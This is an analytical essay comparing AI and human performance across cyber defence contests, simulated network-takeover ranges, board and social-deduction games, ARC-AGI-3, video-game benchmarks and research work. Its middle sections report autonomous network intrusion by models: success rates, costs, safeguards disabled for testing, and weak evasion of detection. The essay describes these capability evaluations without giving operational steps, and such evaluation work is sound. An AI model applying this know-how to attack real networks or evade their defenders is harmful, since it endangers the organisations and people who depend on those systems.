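qweary attacked the students who finished just above the AI, and UT San Antonio (2026) confirms that its team came sixth. The attackers had hidden malicious software on every team's network. When they activated it, nearly every service in the contest went down, and by qweary's account only the San Antonio team stayed up, because it had already found and removed the software. Several other student teams nevertheless finished higher overall, so surviving one surprise attack was only a small part of the score.

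The AI's seventh place out of 11 in 2026 was probably a better performance than its sixth out of nine in 2025. The relative positions are similar, but the 2026 field was stronger because student teams qualify for the national final through regional contests. The competitors were still students rather than professionals, and the AI finished below the middle.

A likely reason AI ranks lower in defence contests than on many puzzle boards is that defenders have to handle many different tasks over two days, against people who respond to what they do. One contest can't separate the effects of variety, length and live opposition. Anthropic observes that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed every time. This explains why defence is hard, but it applies equally to human defenders, so it doesn't explain AI's lower rank.

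### Networks without a defender

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that the model has to take over in a long series of steps. A range resembles a real attack much more closely than a single puzzle does. The institute's first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours.

| Range | Model | Results published | Complete takeovers |
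|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 that finished |
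| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The April results, in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also include ordinary CTF puzzles. No model could solve any of the expert-level ones before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. Claude's failures at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier in April 2025 therefore no longer show what AI can do on expert puzzles.

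The first two ranges were easy targets in some ways, because the model started with access to the network, no defender responded to its actions, and it lost nothing by setting off alarms. Zero Energy was meant to be harder. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find routes the designers hadn't planned.

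Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve it, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it almost certainly solves the range more often than not, though a model with a 78% success rate would also have a run like that about 5% of the time.

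Zero Energy had no active defenders either, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can find an unplanned route through a well-protected network, but weak evidence of how it would do against people who notice the attack and respond.

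Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that this difference matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a higher average success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated network attacks (100% versus 94%) and on finding and exploiting weaknesses (100% versus 85%), but nearly the same rate on evasion (52% versus 51%). Evasion matters little on a range that doesn't punish alarms, but it could be decisive against a live defender. A typical run on Zero Energy also lasted long enough for a security team to notice something and intervene. GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

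On the other hand, many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, so an undefended range may be realistic for them. Attackers can also use AI. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

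Rankings in this field go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about 22-fold (2^(21/4.7)) from Palisade's contests in March 2025 to December 2026, and roughly tripled since the national defence contest in April. The true increase may be larger, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already ahead of this trend in the spring.

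The contests of 2025 and early 2026 can't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would rank against the best human teams today. Nor can its results on Zero Energy, because a range has no rival teams. Rerunning Zero Energy with the same model, but with a human security team on duty in half the attempts, would measure how much the model's success depends on having no live opponent. Giving the defenders an AI assistant in some of those attempts would show how much good tools help people resist a stronger attacker.

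## How do general-purpose models fare in games they were not built for?

GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over the Zero Energy network in all twelve attempts, is a general-purpose model. The champions in chess (Stockfish), poker (Libratus) and Stratego are specialised engines that can't play one another's games. Comparing AI's lead in chess with its rank in a hacking contest therefore means comparing different systems as well as different games.

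### What else changes with openness

More open activities also tend to offer less practice and slower feedback:

| Activity | Leading AI | Fast simulator | How quickly success is known | Human field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | specialised engine | yes | end of each game | very large, many professionals |
| Stratego | specialised engine | yes | end of each game | small |
| Full Diplomacy | planner with a language model | only for the board, not for people | end of each game | small |
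| Hacking puzzles | general-purpose agents | no, the puzzles are new | at once | large, from beginners to experts |
| Running a company | none yet | no | after years | professionals |

Developers have also put very different amounts of work into these games. As with Obscuro in Fog of War chess, less development work makes a machine's lead look smaller than it could be, and having few human competitors makes it look larger.

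A simple formula shows why this is a problem. Suppose the machine's lead L falls both with a game's openness O and with its lack of practice and scoring N:

L = a − bO − cN

Here a is the lead in a closed game with plenty of practice, and b and c are the amounts by which openness and missing practice reduce it. If the open games are always the ones with little practice, so that N = O, the formula becomes L = a − (b + c)O. Researchers could then estimate b + c from a hundred such games, but they couldn't tell whether openness had any effect of its own. To separate the two effects, they need games in which O and N differ. Stratego is one, since it has far more hidden information than poker, but Ataraxos could play 160 million practice games in a simulator. Chess played by a language model is the reverse case, a closed game without the specialised practice.

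### Language models at chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena is a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, in which eight language models played chess. Chessdom reports that the models received the game only as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. According to a launch announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, language models played games "not very well" at the time. Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf to the contest in 2026.

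Engines had by then beaten every human at chess for years, so a closed game evidently doesn't give an AI a lead unless the AI has also learnt to play it well. The organisers' ban on tools also affects whether a general-purpose model counts as a strong chess player, because a model that could run programs might download Stockfish and then play as well as Stockfish does.

The poker and Werewolf results are less useful for comparing models with people, because the models played one another. Kelly reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf rankings in January 2026, partly by noticing when a player's votes didn't fit that player's public claims. But ratings measure only the differences between players in the same group, so rankings without people can't show whether the top model is better than a good human player or worse than a beginner. A few dozen games against people with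 known ratings would answer that question.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) ranks language models across ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and games played through conversation. The ranking uses a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts results as the Elo formula does. Lanctot balances the games so that those with the most matches don't dominate the ranking, and rates each game by the skills it demands. This is close to the right design for studying open-endedness, because the same models play each other in very different games. But the study has no human players, so it can show only whether one model's advantage over another changes from game to game.

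The same limit applies to a contest that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran in the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower. A few evil players know who their teammates are, and their leader, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The others must work out who the Demon is and vote to execute that player. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes AI teams carrying out clever secret schemes and other models exposing them by reasoning together, but it also finds limits in the models' long-range strategy. Models can evidently fool each other, but people may be easier or harder to fool.

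### Games with rules to discover

ARC-AGI-3 tests people and AI systems on small, abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reports that people can solve every game in the set, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

A typical person can't solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, though. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 9 of 13 people finished every level of one game, but only 2 of 12 finished another. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, it sets a somewhat higher standard than the average player's performance would.

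Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed this standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9%. In a slightly different run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Once it had worked out a game's rules, it generally played at least as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to keep an advantage even after AI could finish the games, because it thought AI would need much more trial and error.

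Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. When the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. The games were equally open-ended in both set-ups, and the lower scores in the standard one came largely from lost memory rather than from the unfamiliar rules.

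Results on ARC-AGI-3 also weaken the argument that AI needs someone to provide a simulator. When Astra could run its own code, it wrote a simulator for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, similarly uses a general-purpose model. It can build a working copy of the game, test the copy by trying to prove it wrong, and plan with it. In July 2026, Tycho scored 100% on the public games for $2,986.

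This works because the games are deterministic. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, so a model can work out a rule from a few observations. It can't simulate a suspicious Diplomacy player as reliably. The games also have fixed goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Unknown rules alone no longer keep people ahead of AI, but ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about games that combine unknown rules with live opponents.

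It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. A developer can invent thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, and Hong, Burnham and Bye note in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that developers sometimes train AI to do well on a particular benchmark. Some of the rise from below 1% may therefore come from practice on similar puzzles.

### Games that people play for fun

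People have so far done better than general-purpose models in collections of ordinary video games. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 100 games that an AI had adapted from popular phone and computer games. The 106 human players each tried ten of the games, for two minutes per game. Seven models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played the same games, which paused every second to give the models time to compute their next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

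That figure is a geometric mean, which punishes complete failures severely. Each model scored almost nothing on 30% to 40% of the games, and Ying and colleagues counted any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 30 on the other 65 would get

1^0.35 × 30^0.65 ≈ 9

Even if it had matched people on those 65 games, its overall score would have been only 20. The result therefore mostly reflects a lack of breadth. The models could play many games to some extent, but couldn't play the rest. They did about as badly in puzzles and turn-based games as in fast ones, so slow reactions weren't the main cause. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how things behaved.

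Newer models do much better. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) introduced PlayerBench, a set of 287 tasks, such as building four towers or breaking forty bricks, in 50 web games. A program scores each player's progress from the game's internal state, so nobody has to judge the results. The human players were 15 people trying the games for the first time. Jiang and colleagues also ran the models on GameWorld, an older set of 34 browser games.

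| Player | PlayerBench: average progress | PlayerBench: tasks completed | GameWorld: average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.4% | 51.8% | 64.1% (novice), 82.6% (expert) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 62.0% | 41.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.4% | 36.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 14.3% | 5.2% | 30.0% |

The best models came close to first-time players on PlayerBench but still did worse, even though the games paused for the models and not for the people. However, most of the leading models ran at low reasoning effort, and the limit of 100 steps per attempt may have cut some attempts short. The test also didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. On GameWorld, three models made more progress than the human novice. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the novice and the expert are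 one person each, and that the expert had studied the rules and practised the controls, so neither can represent people in general.

These results, compared with those from ARC-AGI-3, suggest that discovering rules is now easier for AI than playing an ordinary video game, which also requires good timing and close attention to a busy screen. But GPT-6 Astra wasn't tested on PlayerBench, so part of the contrast may come from differences between the models.

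Results can also vary widely within a single game. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that the best models win over 90% of runs of this card-based strategy game on the easiest setting, but at most 20% on the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### What practice changes

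Jiang and colleagues also tested the effect of practice directly, by keeping the games the same and changing how much experience the model had. They recorded 307 hours of AI play and trained Qwen3.5-9B on games outside the test. Its progress on PlayerBench more than doubled, from 14.3% to 31.2%, and on GameWorld it reached 53.1%, up from 30.0%. The test games were as open-ended as before and the model had never practised them, but it had learnt habits that carried over. For example, a smaller model trained in the same way learnt to choose how long to hold down a key, which determines how far a character jumps.

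Using the game score to choose training data also helped. In one comparison, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model made 16.2% progress before training and 23.9% after training on an even sample of the recordings. Progress reached 28.6% when the sample favoured actions that came just before a rise in the score. Some of the extra gain may have come from a better balance between games, which changed at the same time.

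Training also made reasoning more useful. Letting the model reason before it acted added only 1.3 points to its GameWorld score before training, but 19.2 points afterwards. So a general-purpose model may do poorly in an unfamiliar game partly because it hasn't yet learned what to reason about.

A model can also gain experience during the test by playing the same game repeatedly. People routinely do this, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Unless a developer retrains the model, it has to rely on notes or a record of its earlier attempts, which is perhaps why preserving its reasoning helped so much on ARC-AGI-3.

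Openness may still have an effect of its own. The trained model remained far behind people on PlayerBench, possibly because it was small, because it needed more practice, or because there is a limit to how well practice on other games can prepare a player for a new one.

Researchers could separate these causes by making two versions of each game in a large set, one that shows players the rules and the full state of the game and one that hides both. People and copies of one strong model would play both versions. Beforehand, some copies would train for the same number of hours on other games of the same kind, while another copy would get no extra training. If only the untrained copy did worse against people when the rules and state were hidden, lack of practice would be the better explanation. If the trained copies also did worse after long, equal practice, openness itself would be reducing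 the lead.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units of constant size, so ten points on one test may not mean the same as ten on another. The share of human players that the model outscores would be easier to compare across the two versions, as long as the same kinds of people played both.

### Work that is hard to score

Scoring varies even more outside games. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks set by the evaluation group METR (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people in its comparisons are paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

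Models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

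The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A computer can check 10,000 attempts at a programming problem overnight. If an expert needed an hour to judge each design for a new test, judging 10,000 designs would take about five years of full-time work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore warns that the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

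Epoch AI then tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 17 points higher on these tasks, which a person has to grade.

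These tasks are both open and hard to score, so they can't separate the two causes on their own. It helps to sort the results by both:

| | Easy to score | Hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | programming to a set goal: usually level with skilled people or ahead | scoring philosophical arguments: behind people |
| Open task | taking over an unfamiliar network: the best model succeeds every time | designing a useful test of AI: no success |

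In this small sample, whether a task has a clear measure of success predicts AI's results better than how open-ended the task is. AI did well on the network task, which is open-ended but has a clear measure of success, and poorly on philosophical arguments, which are narrower but lack one. But the network had no live defenders or human competitors, and philosophical arguments are narrow only in form, since judging one can require knowledge of almost anything. PlayerBench doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because a program scores every task and people are still ahead. A score may not help a model much if the model hasn't had enough practice with it.

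The choice of human standard also affects the contrast between METR and Epoch. METR compared its models with contractors, while Epoch used the standard it sets for its own staff, who know what the organisation has already published and what its readers need. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level, but neither met the employee standard, which a skilled outsider might well have failed to meet too.
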